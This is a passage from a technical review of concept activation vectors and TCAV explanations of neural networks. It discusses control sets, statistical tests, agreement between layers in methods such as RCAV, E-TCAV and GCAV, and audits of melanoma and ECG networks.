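| Random photographs | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | −0.2 | Striped close-ups with ordinary pictures |
| Dotted close-ups | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, −1) | −0.1 | Stripes with dots |
| Plain close-ups | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0.4 | Stripes with no stripes, other things equal |

All three results are correct. An analyst who used random controls would report that "striped" lowers the class's score, although stripes on their own raise it.

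Another drawback of random controls is that some will contain the concept. If a share *q* of them do, and these otherwise resemble the rest, the difference of means is (1 − *q*) times its value with clean controls. Chairs appear in 16.7% of the ADE20k images, so a "chair" CAV with random controls from that dataset would be about 83% as long. Its direction would stay the same, but the noise would be larger relative to the signal.

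When other concepts serve as controls, the CAV depends on which ones are chosen. Adding "zigzagged" to a list of "striped" and "dotted" changes the "striped" CAV even if the striped pictures stay the same. Controls without the concept come closest to the everyday meaning of the claim, provided they match the concept pictures in other respects. Choosing them by label alone doesn't ensure this match, because pictures without a bed, for example, usually also lack pillows and bedside lamps. The same problem arises with skin images that lack a clinical feature.

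Papers use "random" for different kinds of controls. For Kim and colleagues it means random photographs. Mikriukov and colleagues use "concept-vs-random" for a comparison with one other concept chosen at random. The controls in *Adversarial TCAV* (Soni, Shah and colleagues, 2020) are random tensors, meaning arrays of random numbers. The word "random" in a report could mean any of these, so an auditor should ask to see the controls themselves.

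### Redrawing the controls

Soni and colleagues measured how much redrawing the controls changes how well a CAV retrieves relevant images. They adapted three image networks to 20 ImageNet classes, including two kinds of shark and two kinds of cat. They ranked test images along a "fins" or "tail" CAV and recorded recall, the share of the shark or cat images that the ranking recovered. Across 50 random seeds, the "tail" CAV's recall of cats with VGG16 ranged from 18% to 86%.

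Their remedy first changes each input slightly, in the direction that raises the score of its predicted class. This pushes the concept examples and the controls further apart. They also average ten linear classifiers to get each CAV, a step they don't describe for the standard version. The table shows the range of recall over the 50 seeds, with standard deviations in percentage points.

| Network and concept | Standard CAV | Standard deviation | Modified CAV | Standard deviation |
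|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, fins | 1–41% | 11.1 | 66–83% | 3.4 |
| VGG16, tail | 18–86% | 20.9 | 62–90% | 6.4 |
| ResNet18, fins | 3–77% | 19.3 | 38–76% | 6.0 |
| ResNet18, tail | 3–85% | 14.8 | 69–84% | 4.2 |
| AlexNet, fins | 6–71% | 22.2 | 24–78% | 11.0 |
| AlexNet, tail | 17–63% | 14.6 | 47–69% | 5.2 |

(The table omits a third concept, "fur", because the published results for AlexNet are identical to those for VGG16, which looks like a copying error.)

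Another variant makes the controls perpendicular to the concept examples by removing the part of each control's activations that can be written as a combination of the concept examples' activations. According to the paper's abstract, this variant reduced the standard deviation for tails from 20.85 to 6.4, but in the detailed results, 6.4 is the figure for the simpler version and 12.88 is the figure for this one.

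The improvement in stability may come mostly from averaging. Averaging ten independent results divides the standard deviation by √10, or about 3.2. The reductions in the table range from 2.0 to 3.5 times, and three of the six are within 0.1 of 3.2. Recall is not a simple average, so this match is only suggestive. Still, a standard CAV averaged over ten draws would have been a fairer comparison.

The higher recall is also ambiguous. If the network classifies the tail pictures as cats, the modification makes them more cat-like to the network, and the CAV may turn towards "cat" in general. The CAV would then find more cats without representing tails any better.

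Controls made of random numbers probably also exaggerate the problem. A classifier can separate tail pictures from noise by recognising photographs, and all the test images are photographs. The range from 18% to 86% is therefore evidence about one procedure, and an auditor who uses photographs as controls may see much less variation.

Wenkmann and Garreau cite this work as evidence that CAVs are sensitive to the choice of data. They say that the modified inputs make the vectors more stable and that the perpendicular controls improve separation, but they don't test either claim. They recommend averaging over several draws, which doesn't change the inputs.

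Their experiments show that newer networks have the same problem. At one CLIP layer, the curves they fitted imply that the standard deviation of the TCAV score would level off at about 0.04 with logistic regression and 0.14 with a support vector machine, however many controls each run used. These experiments repeatedly drew examples from the same sources, so they can't show whether a newer network would give more similar CAVs for ADE20k and Pascal. The comparison of those two datasets used only one ResNet18, and Ramaswamy and colleagues list the single setting as a limitation.

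### A stricter comparison with chance

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, propose two changes to TCAV, under the name RCAV. The first replaces the gradient with an actual step along the CAV:

change = *h*(*f*(x) + α*v*) − *h*(*f*(x))

Here *h* returns the predicted probability of the class, and α is the step size, which they set to 10. The gradient describes only an infinitesimal step, so it can miss effects that appear only with larger steps. But a large step can be a problem if it produces activations that no real picture would.

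The second change replaces the t-test with a permutation test, similar to the shuffling test described earlier for the whole grid. Each CAV separates one concept from all the others in a list, and the test shuffles which pictures are labelled as examples of that concept. After 500 shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffled scores at least as far from neutral as the real one.

One experiment estimated false positives by testing concepts that seemed unrelated to the class, such as colours for "apron" and textures for "great white shark", at several layers of GoogLeNet. Every pair was significant under TCAV's t-test, while none was significant under RCAV after correction for multiple tests. Without the correction, 5% of the colour results and 13% of the texture results were significant under RCAV.

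The new score and the permutation test both contributed. For the shark textures, again without the correction, the new score with the old t-test gave 93% false positives, and the old score with the permutation test gave 60%. The t-test's failure fits the problem described earlier, that the repeated runs share one concept set.

Pfau and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether the network ignores these concepts. Aprons, for example, may well have typical colours. A test that rejected everything would also have no false positives, so Pfau and colleagues repeated two of Kim and colleagues' experiments. The permutation test still accepted some concepts, although the right answers in those experiments are also unknown.

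They did have a known answer for a set of images of lymph node tissue. They raised the contrast of the cancerous samples, trained a network on the images, and then measured how much its prediction for each test image moved when they changed the contrast by 3%. Given two images, RCAV correctly identified the more sensitive one in 92% of cases, against 45% for TCAV. Those figures come from the layer where TCAV did worst. Over the four layers they tested, RCAV scored between 83% and 92% and TCAV between 45% and 70%. RCAV still has a clear advantage, but the test ranks individual images, while TCAV scores describe whole classes.

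They advise taking the same number of concept examples from each class, so that the concept doesn't become a stand-in for a class. If several concept sets are available, they prefer the one whose shuffled scores vary least. This makes a real effect easier to detect, but it doesn't show which set represents the concept best. An auditor who chooses a set this way should still report the results for the others.

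### Reading a disagreement

Suppose one team defines "striped" with pictures of fabrics and gets a TCAV score of 0.9 for zebras, while another team uses pictures of striped animals and gets 0.5. Pooling the pictures would produce a single score but could hide the disagreement. If the two CAVs are perpendicular and equally long, the pooled CAV lies 45 degrees from each and may represent neither team's concept well.

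Noise is the easiest explanation to check. Each team splits its pictures in half at random and fits a CAV to each half, with separate draws of controls. If the scores from the two halves of the fabric set differ as much as the fabric scores differ from the animal scores, noise could account for the difference between the teams, and both need more pictures or more runs.

If the halves agree within each team, the teams should compare their controls next. If one team used random photographs and the other used dotted textures, they asked different questions. Both teams should then refit their CAVs with the same controls. If the scores now agree, neither original result was wrong, but each should be labeled with its controls.

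Any remaining difference between the two teams' scores may come from a biased set of examples. The fabrics are all close-ups and the animals mostly stand in grass, so one team can use close-ups of plain fabrics as controls and the other can use unstriped animals in grass. If this brings the scores closer together, something other than stripes influenced at least one of them. Brown and Kvinge (2023) warn that whoever supplies the concept examples may be able to distort the explanation, so an auditor needs examples gathered independently.

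If the scores still differ with large sets and well-matched controls, the concept may be ill-defined for this network. The network may represent stripes on cloth and stripes on fur differently, even though people use one word for both. The auditor can check this by testing each CAV on the other team's pictures. If the fabric CAV doesn't separate striped animals from plain ones, the auditor should report "striped fabric" and "striped fur" as two concepts. Sometimes the word is vague to people too, which the auditor can check by asking several people to sort the same pictures independently.

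## Whether different layers should agree, and whether they do

Two layers can have different TCAV scores even when the analyst uses the same pictures, controls and estimator for both, and the difference may remain even with more data. It counts against the explanation only if the layers should agree.

### When two CAVs have the same effect

Nicolson and colleagues define agreement by what happens inside the network when someone moves the activations along a CAV. Let *g* be the part of the network between an earlier layer and a later one, so that activations *a* in the earlier layer become *g*(*a*) in the later one. Suppose an analyst has a "striped" CAV for each layer, *u* for the earlier and *v* for the later. The two CAVs are layer-consistent if, for every input,

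*g*(*a* + *u*) = *g*(*a*) + *v*

Adding *u* at the earlier layer puts the later layer in the same state as adding *v* there directly, so everything after that point, including the class scores, is also identical.

Such a pair exists only if *g* has the form

*g*(*a*) = *p*(*a*) + *Ma* + *b*

where *M* is a matrix, *b* is a constant and *p* is periodic along *u*, meaning that *p*(*a* + *u*) = *p*(*a*). Nicolson and colleagues prove this by differentiating the first equation and integrating the result, but there is a shorter way to see it. Pick a matrix *M* for which *Mu* = *v*, and subtract *Ma* from *g*(*a*). Moving from *a* to *a* + *u* adds *v* to both terms, so the difference stays the same. That difference is the periodic part plus the constant.

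A linear *g* qualifies, because a constant *p* is periodic. But neural networks apply non-linear functions between layers, most often a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose *u* raises one activation by 1 just before a ReLU. The output rises by 1 if the activation was 2, by 0.5 if it was −0.5, and not at all if it was −3, so no single *v* matches all three cases. A network could in principle approximate a function that repeats with exactly the period *u*, but Nicolson and colleagues think this is unlikely.

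The theorem is about exact equality for every possible input, which is a very strict standard. If real photographs always kept that activation above zero, the output would always rise by 1, and the two CAVs would be consistent on every real photograph. The theorem therefore shows that we shouldn't expect exact consistency, but not how large the differences will be.

### Why scores can still agree

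TCAV scores can agree without layer consistency because they depend only on the signs of the sensitivities. The chain rule of calculus shows what has to match. If *J*(*a*) is the matrix of rates at which the later activations change with the earlier ones, the sensitivity in the earlier layer is

S(x) = ∇*h*(*g*(*a*)) · *J*(*a*)*u*

where *h* is the part of the network after the later layer. This is the sensitivity that the later layer would give if its CAV were *J*(*a*)*u*, the earlier CAV carried forward through the network. The layers agree on an input whenever *J*(*a*)*u* and the later CAV, *v*, give the same sign.

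Suppose the later layer's first activation responds to fine parallel lines and its second to broad bands, and the gradient there is (1, −1) for every zebra photograph. The earlier layer's "striped" CAV, carried forward, is (1, 0.2), because the earlier layer mostly picks up fine lines. This gives a sensitivity of 0.8 and a TCAV score of 1. The later layer's own "striped" CAV is (0.4, 1), which gives a sensitivity of −0.6 and a TCAV score of 0. The analyst used the same pictures and the same word for both CAVs, but they represent different versions of the concept, so each score is correct for the direction it tests.

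### How far apart the CAVs are

To measure the mismatch, Nicolson and colleagues use the consistency error, which is the distance between the two sides of the definition:

error = ‖*g*(*a* + *u*) − (*g*(*a*) + *v*)‖

They scale each step to about 1% of the average length of the activations in its layer, to keep the altered activations close to realistic ones. An error of zero would mean the two steps have the same effect. Other values are hard to interpret alone, so they compare the later layer's CAV with a vector they optimised to minimise the error, and with random CAVs and random directions.

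For "striped" in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the ordinary CAV's error was smaller than the random vectors' but larger than the optimised vector's. The layers' CAVs are therefore related, though not as closely as they could be. The optimised vector still had some error. The optimisation reached almost the same error from different starting points, so the remaining mismatch probably comes from the network rather than a poor search. Changing the size of the later step also didn't reduce the error much.

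Nicolson and colleagues suggest that CAVs in different layers represent different components of a concept. As informal evidence, they altered random noise to produce images whose activations point strongly along a CAV. For "car", CAVs from early layers gave box-like shapes unrecognisable as cars, while those from later layers gave whole sections of cars. An auditor who reports that "car" matters to a class could therefore mean that box-like shapes matter or that sections of cars do, depending on the layer.

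### How often the scores contradict each other

The clearest contradiction is in the Elements network, where the TCAV score for "cross" in the class "solid red squares" was above the null score in one layer and below it in the next. Poor CAVs don't explain this, because classifiers recognised the shapes with over 93% accuracy in each layer tested. By the class definition, a cross should hardly matter, because it only takes up one of the four places where a solid red square could be. The higher score therefore looks more suspect than the lower one, but an auditor of an ordinary network wouldn't have a class definition to check against.

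Layers can also disagree about whether there is an effect. In the ResNet-50, a late layer's scores indicated that stripes favour the classes "tiger" and "leopard", while earlier layers showed no such effect. CAV accuracy was above 96% in all of these layers.

To find out how common contradictions are, Nicolson and colleagues count how many layers fall on the same side of the null score. If *k* of *L* layers are above it, the layer consistency score is

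consistency = |2*k*/*L* − 1|

With four layers, the score is 1 if all are on the same side, 0.5 if they split three to one, and 0 if they split evenly.

| Network | Concept–class pairs | Mean consistency | At or below 0.5 | Exactly 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network trained on Elements | 690 | 0.841 | 23% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 96 | 0.868 | 14% | 2.1% |

Complete disagreement is rare, but a substantial split occurs in about one pair in four or seven. The means look less impressive next to what chance would produce. If each of four layers landed above or below the null score by an independent coin flip, the mean would be

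(2 × 1 + 8 × 0.5 + 6 × 0) / 16 = 0.375

because 2 of the 16 possible outcomes are unanimous, 8 are three to one and 6 are even. For eight layers, the number used for ImageNet, it would be about 0.27. The same coin flips would put 88% of four-layer pairs and 93% of eight-layer pairs at or below 0.5, so the networks are far more consistent than that.

However, layers are not independent, because each one computes its activations from those of the layer before, and the same pictures define the concept in all of them. An accidental feature of the pictures can therefore push several layers to the same side. The auditor could get a fairer baseline from the mock concept sets described earlier by using each one in every layer and computing its consistency score. If the mock concepts averaged 0.7, a score of 0.84 would be much weaker evidence than the comparison with 0.375 suggests.

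The score also ignores how far each layer's TCAV score is from the null. If the null score is 0.5 and all the scores differ significantly from it, layers with TCAV scores of 0.55 and 0.99 count as agreeing, while layers with 0.49 and 0.51 count as disagreeing. Nicolson and colleagues describe the measure as applying to significant scores, so a concept with a significant score in only one layer could appear perfectly consistent.

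### Layers followed only by a linear map

One proposed solution is to use the last suitable layer instead of comparing layers. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) starts from the layers that Nicolson and colleagues exclude, which have no non-linear function after them. At these layers, the sensitivity is *w* · *v* for every input, where *w* is the fixed list of weights for the class and *v* is the CAV. The score depends only on the sign of *w* · *v*, so a single CAV can only score 0 or 1.

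Aslam and colleagues treat this as an advantage, because one dot product replaces a separate gradient for each photograph. The change cut the running time by 13% to 32% in their tests. But the score doesn't measure strength, so concepts with *w* · *v* = 0.001 and *w* · *v* = 5 both score 1.

At this layer, the average TCAV score over repeated runs measures how repeatable the sign of *w* · *v* is. Suppose an analyst fits 30 CAVs and gets an average score of 0.8. This means that 24 of the 30 CAVs had a positive dot product with *w*, and that each of those 24 gave a positive sensitivity for every zebra photograph. At other layers, the same average could mean that 80% of the photographs have positive sensitivity. An auditor who uses this layer should also report the size of *w* · *v* and compare it with the values for random CAVs.

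### Does the last layer represent the others?

Aslam and colleagues propose using the penultimate layer, the one just before the final linear map, in place of the few layers before it. This is only reasonable if those layers would have given similar scores. For each concept, they measure agreement as

agreement = 1 − |TCAV score in the earlier layer − TCAV score in the penultimate layer|

and average it over the concepts. The formula has a simple interpretation. If the two scores are 0.9 and 0.6, the layers agree about whether the concept passes any threshold below 0.6 or above 0.9, but disagree about thresholds in between. They agree on 70% of all possible thresholds, and the formula gives 0.7.

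Aslam and colleagues test three image networks and one text network, RoBERTa, on five datasets: celebrity faces (CelebA), skin lesions, synthetic images of geometric shapes, ImageNet photographs, and online comments labelled as toxic or not. The experiments cover 28 concepts and 50 concept-class pairs. When they use the difference of means, which they call SignalCAV, they report that agreement is mostly above 0.75 for the four layers before the penultimate one.

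The threshold of 0.75 needs a baseline too. If two scores were independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, they would differ by 1/3 on average, for an agreement of 0.67. The threshold is only a quarter of the way from 0.67 to perfect agreement. If both scores were always 0 or 1, as they are in a single run at the penultimate layer, independent coin flips would give an agreement of 0.5. But if nearly every concept in a study scores close to 1 in every layer, agreement will be high even between mismatched concepts. An auditor can check for this by comparing the earlier layer's score for "striped" with the penultimate layer's score for "dotted", and so on through the list.

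For the three image networks, 45 of the 60 published agreement values for the difference of means are above 0.75, and 12 are below 0.67. The ResNet-50 results show how much these values depend on the data. The first row is for the layer closest to the penultimate one.

| Layer | Faces | Skin lesions | Shapes | ImageNet | ImageNet, support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
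| 4.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| 4.0 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 3.5 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 3.4 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

The first row is hardly evidence when the estimator is the difference of means. Only an averaging step separates layer 4.2 from the penultimate layer, and averaging is linear. Subtracting two means and then averaging over the grid gives the same result as averaging first and then subtracting, so both layers must have the same sensitivity when the same examples are used. The same is true of the last layer before the averaging step in Inception, another of the image networks. Excluding these eight values leaves 52, of which 37 are above 0.75.

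On ImageNet, agreement falls quickly. An agreement of 0.24 means the two layers' scores differ by 0.76 on average, so the layers give nearly opposite answers. This test used only the concept "stripes" and a few animal classes, but people use TCAV for questions like this. DenseNet, the third image network, has isolated failures. In one, agreement on the faces was 0.20 at the layer nearest the penultimate one, but 0.999 at the next layer back. Each DenseNet layer adds a few new channels to those already computed, so a CAV from one layer may cover only a small part of what the classifier receives.

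### How much of the disagreement comes from the estimator

Aslam and colleagues attribute much of the variation between layers to the support vector machine, and some results support this. In the face data, over 99% of people with blond hair wear no necktie, so a network could use neckties as evidence against blond hair. With the difference of means, "necktie" scored 1 for the class "not blond" in every layer tested of all three image networks. With the support vector machine, it scored 0.45 in the DenseNet layer nearest the penultimate one, with a standard deviation of 0.34, and this was not significantly different from chance. In RoBERTa, a comparison using only three concepts gave an agreement of 1.00 in all five layers with the difference of means and 0.44 to 0.70 with the support vector machine.

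The ImageNet columns of the table show the reverse. The difference of means varied less between repeated runs of ResNet-50 than the support vector machine did (average standard deviation 0.05 against 0.13), but it agreed less between layers. Repeatability within a layer and agreement between layers are therefore separate properties, and improving one can leave the other unchanged or make it worse.

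Aslam and colleagues suspect that the difference of means gives a worse CAV on complex data, and they recommend the support vector machine for ImageNet because it gives higher agreement between layers. Choosing on that basis is questionable. In planted-concept tests by Pahde and colleagues, where the true direction was known, the difference of means came closer to it. Those tests used simpler images, so the finding may not carry over to ImageNet. But if an analyst chooses an estimator because it makes the layers agree, that agreement no longer independently supports the result.

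### Training the layers to agree

He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, go further and build agreement into the CAVs by replacing each concept's separate layer CAVs with one global vector. They argue that analysts have no clear rule for picking a layer, that a rule for one network may not suit a deeper one, and that single layers sometimes give high scores to irrelevant concepts. In one layer of GoogLeNet, for example, every texture they tested scored high for "zebra". They reason that each layer captures a different part of a concept, so a vector that combines the layers should represent the concept better than any single layer does.

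The method has three stages:

1. For each layer, a small network called an autoencoder compresses the CAVs to a common length, and learns to reconstruct the originals from the compressed versions.
2. A second network learns to give similar representations to CAVs for the same concept from different layers, and different ones to random CAVs.
3. A third network combines the aligned CAVs into one global vector. The autoencoders then translate this vector back into a CAV for each layer, and the analyst computes TCAV scores as usual.

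The training objective in the third stage is a weighted sum of two terms. The first is the variance of the TCAV scores across layers, so training directly rewards CAVs that give every layer the same score. The second penalises reconstructed CAVs that point away from the originals.

Unsurprisingly, the spread of scores across layers fell for all nine concept–class pairs in all three networks. The table gives the mean score for "zebra" across layers, with the standard deviation in brackets.

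| Network | Concept | Separate CAVs | Global vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Striped | 0.78 (0.19) | 0.70 (0.04) |
| GoogLeNet | Zigzagged | 0.65 (0.23) | 0.50 (0.03) |
| GoogLeNet | Dotted | 0.46 (0.22) | 0.37 (0.02) |
| ResNet50V2 | Striped | 0.59 (0.07) | 0.60 (0.05) |
| ResNet50V2 | Zigzagged | 0.58 (0.05) | 0.60 (0.05) |
| MobileNetV2 | Striped | 0.60 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.02) |
| MobileNetV2 | Zigzagged | 0.62 (0.10) | 0.63 (0.03) |

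The GoogLeNet results look sensible because stripes stand out more clearly after training. But He and colleagues list "zigzagged" as irrelevant to zebras, and with the global vector it scores as high as "striped" in ResNet50V2 and slightly higher in MobileNetV2. These networks may really respond to zigzags, which resemble stripes. If they don't, training has kept the error and made it look more certain.

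Two further results suggest that agreement between layers is, by itself, weak evidence for an explanation. When He and colleagues removed the terms that keep the vectors close to the original CAVs, the scores collapsed to about 0.5 in every layer, so the layers agreed almost perfectly but the explanation was no longer informative. When they kept those terms but changed the weights in the training objectives, the mean score for "striped" in GoogLeNet ranged from 0.51 to 0.84. Analysts who use the method must choose these weights instead of a layer, and their choice can affect the conclusion.

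### Whether optimised agreement is still evidence

Agreement between layers supports an explanation only to the extent that it is more likely when the explanation is true than when it is false. Suppose separate CAVs agree across layers with probability 0.8 if the network uses stripes and 0.2 if it doesn't. Starting from even odds, agreement raises the probability that the network uses stripes to 0.8. If training makes agreement almost certain either way, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.95, agreement raises it only to 0.51. These numbers are invented, but any method that makes layers agree whether or not the explanation is true will weaken agreement as evidence in the same way.

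A global vector can still be useful. If several layers give noisy estimates of the same thing, combining them reduces the noise, just as averaging repeated runs does. Some uses also need one summary per concept, such as ranking a hundred concepts for closer study. But if layers measure different things, a single vector averages those different measurements together. He and colleagues and Nicolson and colleagues both observe that layers capture different aspects of a concept, but they draw opposite conclusions. He and colleagues combine the layers into one vector, while Nicolson and colleagues recommend creating CAVs for several layers and comparing the results.

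Support for the global vector would have to come from something that training did not optimise. He and colleagues ran two such tests. In the first, they mapped where in a picture each concept is active. The global vector's maps follow the zebra's body more closely than the original maps, which also cover parts of the sky. In the second, they altered the pictures of "dotted" so that one GoogLeNet layer would respond to them as it does to stripes. In that layer, the ordinary TCAV score for "zebra" rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the global vector's score rose from 0.38 to 0.49. The global vector's mean score across all layers still rose from 0.37 to 0.53, and the attack targeted only one layer. An attacker who targeted the combined vector might distort its scores more.

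An auditor could leave some layers out of the variance term and check whether their scores agree with those of the other layers. An auditor could also train global vectors for sets of random photographs. If these meaningless concepts also get steady scores, then steady scores are not evidence for the real concepts.

Another option is to redesign the network instead of the explanation. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a type of model whose concepts are part of its own computation, so a user can trace their contribution to a class score from any layer. This doesn't help an auditor who has to examine a network already trained in the usual way.

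### Choosing layers in advance

Since scores can differ between layers, an auditor who looks at the scores first can find a layer to support almost any conclusion. CAV accuracy on new examples is a better basis for choosing layers, because the auditor can measure it without computing any TCAV scores. The best layer also depends on the concept. Pahde and colleagues point to early layers for colours and edges, and later ones for things like sticking plasters. In the plan, the auditor can set a minimum accuracy, such as 90%, and include every candidate layer that reaches it. Accurate layers can still contradict each other, as they did for "cross", but the minimum excludes layers where a disagreement would mean little.

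It also helps to choose layers that are far apart. Four neighbouring layers may share most of their information, so their agreement adds little to the result from one of them. Testing one layer from each major block of the network is more demanding for the same amount of computation. Layers followed only by a linear map belong in a separate column, with the size of *w* · *v* instead of a percentage.

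### Reading a sign change

If "striped" scores 0.9 for zebras in one layer and 0.1 in a later one, averaging the scores gives 0.5, which would wrongly suggest that stripes have no effect in either layer. The auditor should keep the two results separate and look for the cause of the difference.

The auditor can first test for chance by checking whether both scores, averaged over repeated runs, are clearly on opposite sides of their null scores. The auditor can also refit the CAVs with another estimator, which takes little compute. If the sign flips with the estimator, it is not a reliable finding about the layer. The typical size of the sensitivities matters too, since a sign change between two negligible effects has no practical importance.

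The gradient may mislead, especially in the earlier layer, which has more non-linear functions after it. If the class score along the CAV changes as *t* − *t*², where *t* is the distance moved, the gradient at the start is +1, but a step of 2 lowers the score by 2. An auditor who tried several sizes of the finite steps that Pfau and colleagues use would see this.

If the sign change remains, the auditor can use the chain rule for a more direct test. For each zebra photograph, the auditor takes a small step along the earlier CAV and records how the later layer's activations change. The average change becomes a new CAV for the later layer. If this carried-forward CAV scores close to 0.9, like the earlier layer, while the later layer's own CAV still scores 0.1, the two original CAVs represent different things, and the auditor can look for the difference by checking which pictures lie furthest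 along each one. If the carried-forward CAV doesn't reproduce the earlier score, the effect of the step probably varies too much between photographs for any single direction in the later layer to represent it.

Explaining why the sign changes between layers does not show whether stripes raise or lower the zebra score overall. An auditor can test this without choosing a layer by adding or removing stripes in the photographs, provided the edit changes nothing else. Until someone has done this, the auditor can report how the score changes along each layer's CAV, but not a single direction for the effect of stripes.

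## Two medical case studies: melanoma and atrial fibrillation

Many of these checks matter most for medical networks, and two audits ran several of them together. Nicolson and colleagues varied the controls and the layers for a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. A second team did the same for a network that detects atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, and also retrained the network with new training seeds, the numbers that determine a training run's random starting weights and the order of its data.

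### A skin cancer network with consistent scores

Nicolson and colleagues modelled their audit on a 2023 study by Yan et al., who used CAVs from a single layer of a skin cancer network. That study's images are not public, so Nicolson and colleagues trained their own ResNet-50 on ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin images. This model detected melanoma with an AUC of 0.91.

The concept images came from derm7pt, a collection in which experts labelled 12 clinical concepts. For a feature such as vascular structures (visible blood vessels), an image can be labelled regular, irregular or absent. Nicolson and colleagues labelled three possible confounders by hand: rulers, dark corners left by a circular lens opening, and black rectangles along the border. They used 70 images per concept and fitted 30 CAVs for each concept, drawing new controls each time.

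A hospital would have found the first scores reassuring. Irregular and atypical features scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and many clinical concepts had similar scores at every layer. These results held when images labelled "absent" replaced the random controls. The confounders were often not significant.

With random controls, the CAV classifiers for the clinical concepts were right on 50–65% of new images, where guessing gives 50%. With "absent" controls they reached 60–75%, compared with 80–90% for the confounders. If the concept and control activations along a CAV follow bell curves of equal width, 90% accuracy means that their averages are about 2.6 standard deviations apart, and 60% means about 0.5. None of the clinical CAVs would have met the 90% minimum that Nicolson and colleagues set for their other experiments. Yet the less accurate CAVs gave much the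 same TCAV scores as the more accurate ones, so an auditor who saw only the scores would have had no reason to suspect that some CAVs were inaccurate.

The agreement between layers may come from using the same 70 pictures for every CAV. If those pictures happen to show larger or darker lesions than the controls, every CAV may partly reflect that difference. Repeating the analysis with mock concept sets of 70 random skin images would show how much agreement such chance differences can produce.

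### Opposite concepts that looked alike

Nicolson and colleagues also compared the directions of the CAVs. They expected opposites, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, to be less alike than unrelated concepts. With "absent" controls, they often found the reverse. The CAV for regular vascular structures had a cosine of 0.11 with the CAV for irregular vascular structures, and a zero or negative cosine with every other concept's CAV. With random controls, this pattern disappeared. They suspect that the opposites look alike because they share a control set. They conclude that these CAVs don't represent the concepts they are named after, and they reject both versions of the clinical scores.

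"Absent" controls should produce some of this resemblance even when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose one activation responds to visible vessels and another to their irregularity, and the two average (1, 0.9) for irregular vessels, (1, −0.9) for regular ones and (0, 0) for none. Subtracting the controls gives the CAVs (1, 0.9) and (1, −0.9). Their cosine is about 0.1 because both partly encode the presence of vessels. If the melanoma score rises with the first activation and doesn't depend on the second, both CAVs get a TCAV score of 1, and an auditor would report that irregular vessels raise the melanoma score when any vessels do.

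A dermatologist cares about how irregular vessels differ from regular ones. Using regular vessels as the controls would remove the part the two share and leave (0, 1.8). Nicolson and colleagues tested only random and "absent" controls for the clinical concepts.

Sharing control pictures also gives CAVs some of the same random error. If two difference-of-means CAVs used the same controls, and all the sets had equal size and spread and no real differences between them, the CAVs' cosine would still be about 0.5, because half of the random error in each would come from the controls. The low accuracy is therefore a stronger reason to reject the clinical scores than the resemblance between opposites, which might only mean that the CAVs need longer names, such as "irregular vessels rather than none".

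### Rulers, dark corners and artefacts the network never saw

The CAVs for the confounders were much more accurate. In the earlier layers, the dark-corner CAV had its largest entries in the corners of the image, as expected, but the dark-border CAV had its largest entries only at the top. Nicolson and colleagues suspected a bias in the images, so they randomly flipped them and refitted the confounder CAVs. This raised the accuracy of every confounder CAV and made more of the scores significant. The earlier non-significant results were therefore weak evidence that the network ignored the confounders.

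The refitted scores were still mostly inconclusive. For rulers, the score was above the null score at one layer and below it at a later one, and the accuracies of the two CAVs differed by less than one percentage point, so there was no good reason to prefer either. The network seemed sensitive to dark corners, but the scores varied widely between runs. Darkening the corners of the test images and recording the change in the melanoma score would test this more directly.

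A confounder can also score high because of the pictures used in the audit. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained skin cancer networks on ISIC 2019 images, with a microscope-lens artefact pasted into some of the melanoma images. They then audited one of these networks with pictures that also contained a timestamp, which was absent from the training images and tended to appear together with the microscope artefact. The importance shares of 18 concepts and classes summed to 100%, so an equal share would be about 5.6%. Ordinary CAVs gave the timestamp between 0.5% and 11%, depending on the link between the two artefacts in the audit set. Difference-of-means CAVs gave it a steadier share of about 9%.

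Rane and colleagues treat zero as the right answer, since the network can't have learned to rely on something it never saw. That is reasonable for learned shortcuts, but an unfamiliar mark could still change a network's score by accident. Such an accident less easily explains the swings between audits, because the network was the same in all of them. An auditor testing for rulers can reduce the problem by choosing ruler and control pictures with the same mix of diagnoses. The heart study used a version of this control.

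### A heart rhythm network

Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, trained a small convolutional network to recognise atrial fibrillation (AF) in electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. They used 84 recordings of about a day each, cut into 10-second windows. The network reached an AUC of 0.976 on patients who were not in the training data.

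They took three concepts from the recordings' annotations: irregular timing between beats, the share of abnormal (ectopic) beats, and how close a window is to a change of rhythm. They fitted CAVs after the second, third and fourth of the network's four main blocks, here called early, middle and final. For each of the nine combinations of concept and depth, they fitted 200 CAVs, each on a new draw of up to 300 windows with the concept and 300 without it, and compared the scores with those of 200 CAVs fitted on randomly labelled windows.

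Redrawing the concept examples as well as the controls improves on the usual practice. But a day contains 8,640 ten-second windows, so a few patients with many ectopic beats could supply most of a concept set, and windows from one person resemble each other. Resampling whole patients would show whether a CAV depends on those few patients. Jennah and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't control for differences between patients.

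Eight of the nine results were statistically significant, though with 200 runs even a small gap can be significant. Irregular timing is a defining feature of AF, yet its scores were unexpectedly below the null score at the middle and final depths. Taken literally, this means making a window's activations more "irregular" lowers the network's confidence in AF.

### Taking the diagnosis out of the CAV

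Windows with irregular timing are more likely to show AF. A CAV that separates them from other windows may therefore represent the diagnosis rather than the timing, and moving towards AF would be expected to raise the AF score. To prevent this, Jennah and colleagues rebuilt every CAV from windows without AF. The table gives the direction of each result before and after this control, then the results with the control for five networks trained with different seeds.

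| Concept and depth | All windows | Non-AF windows only | Five networks: positive / negative / not significant | Published verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
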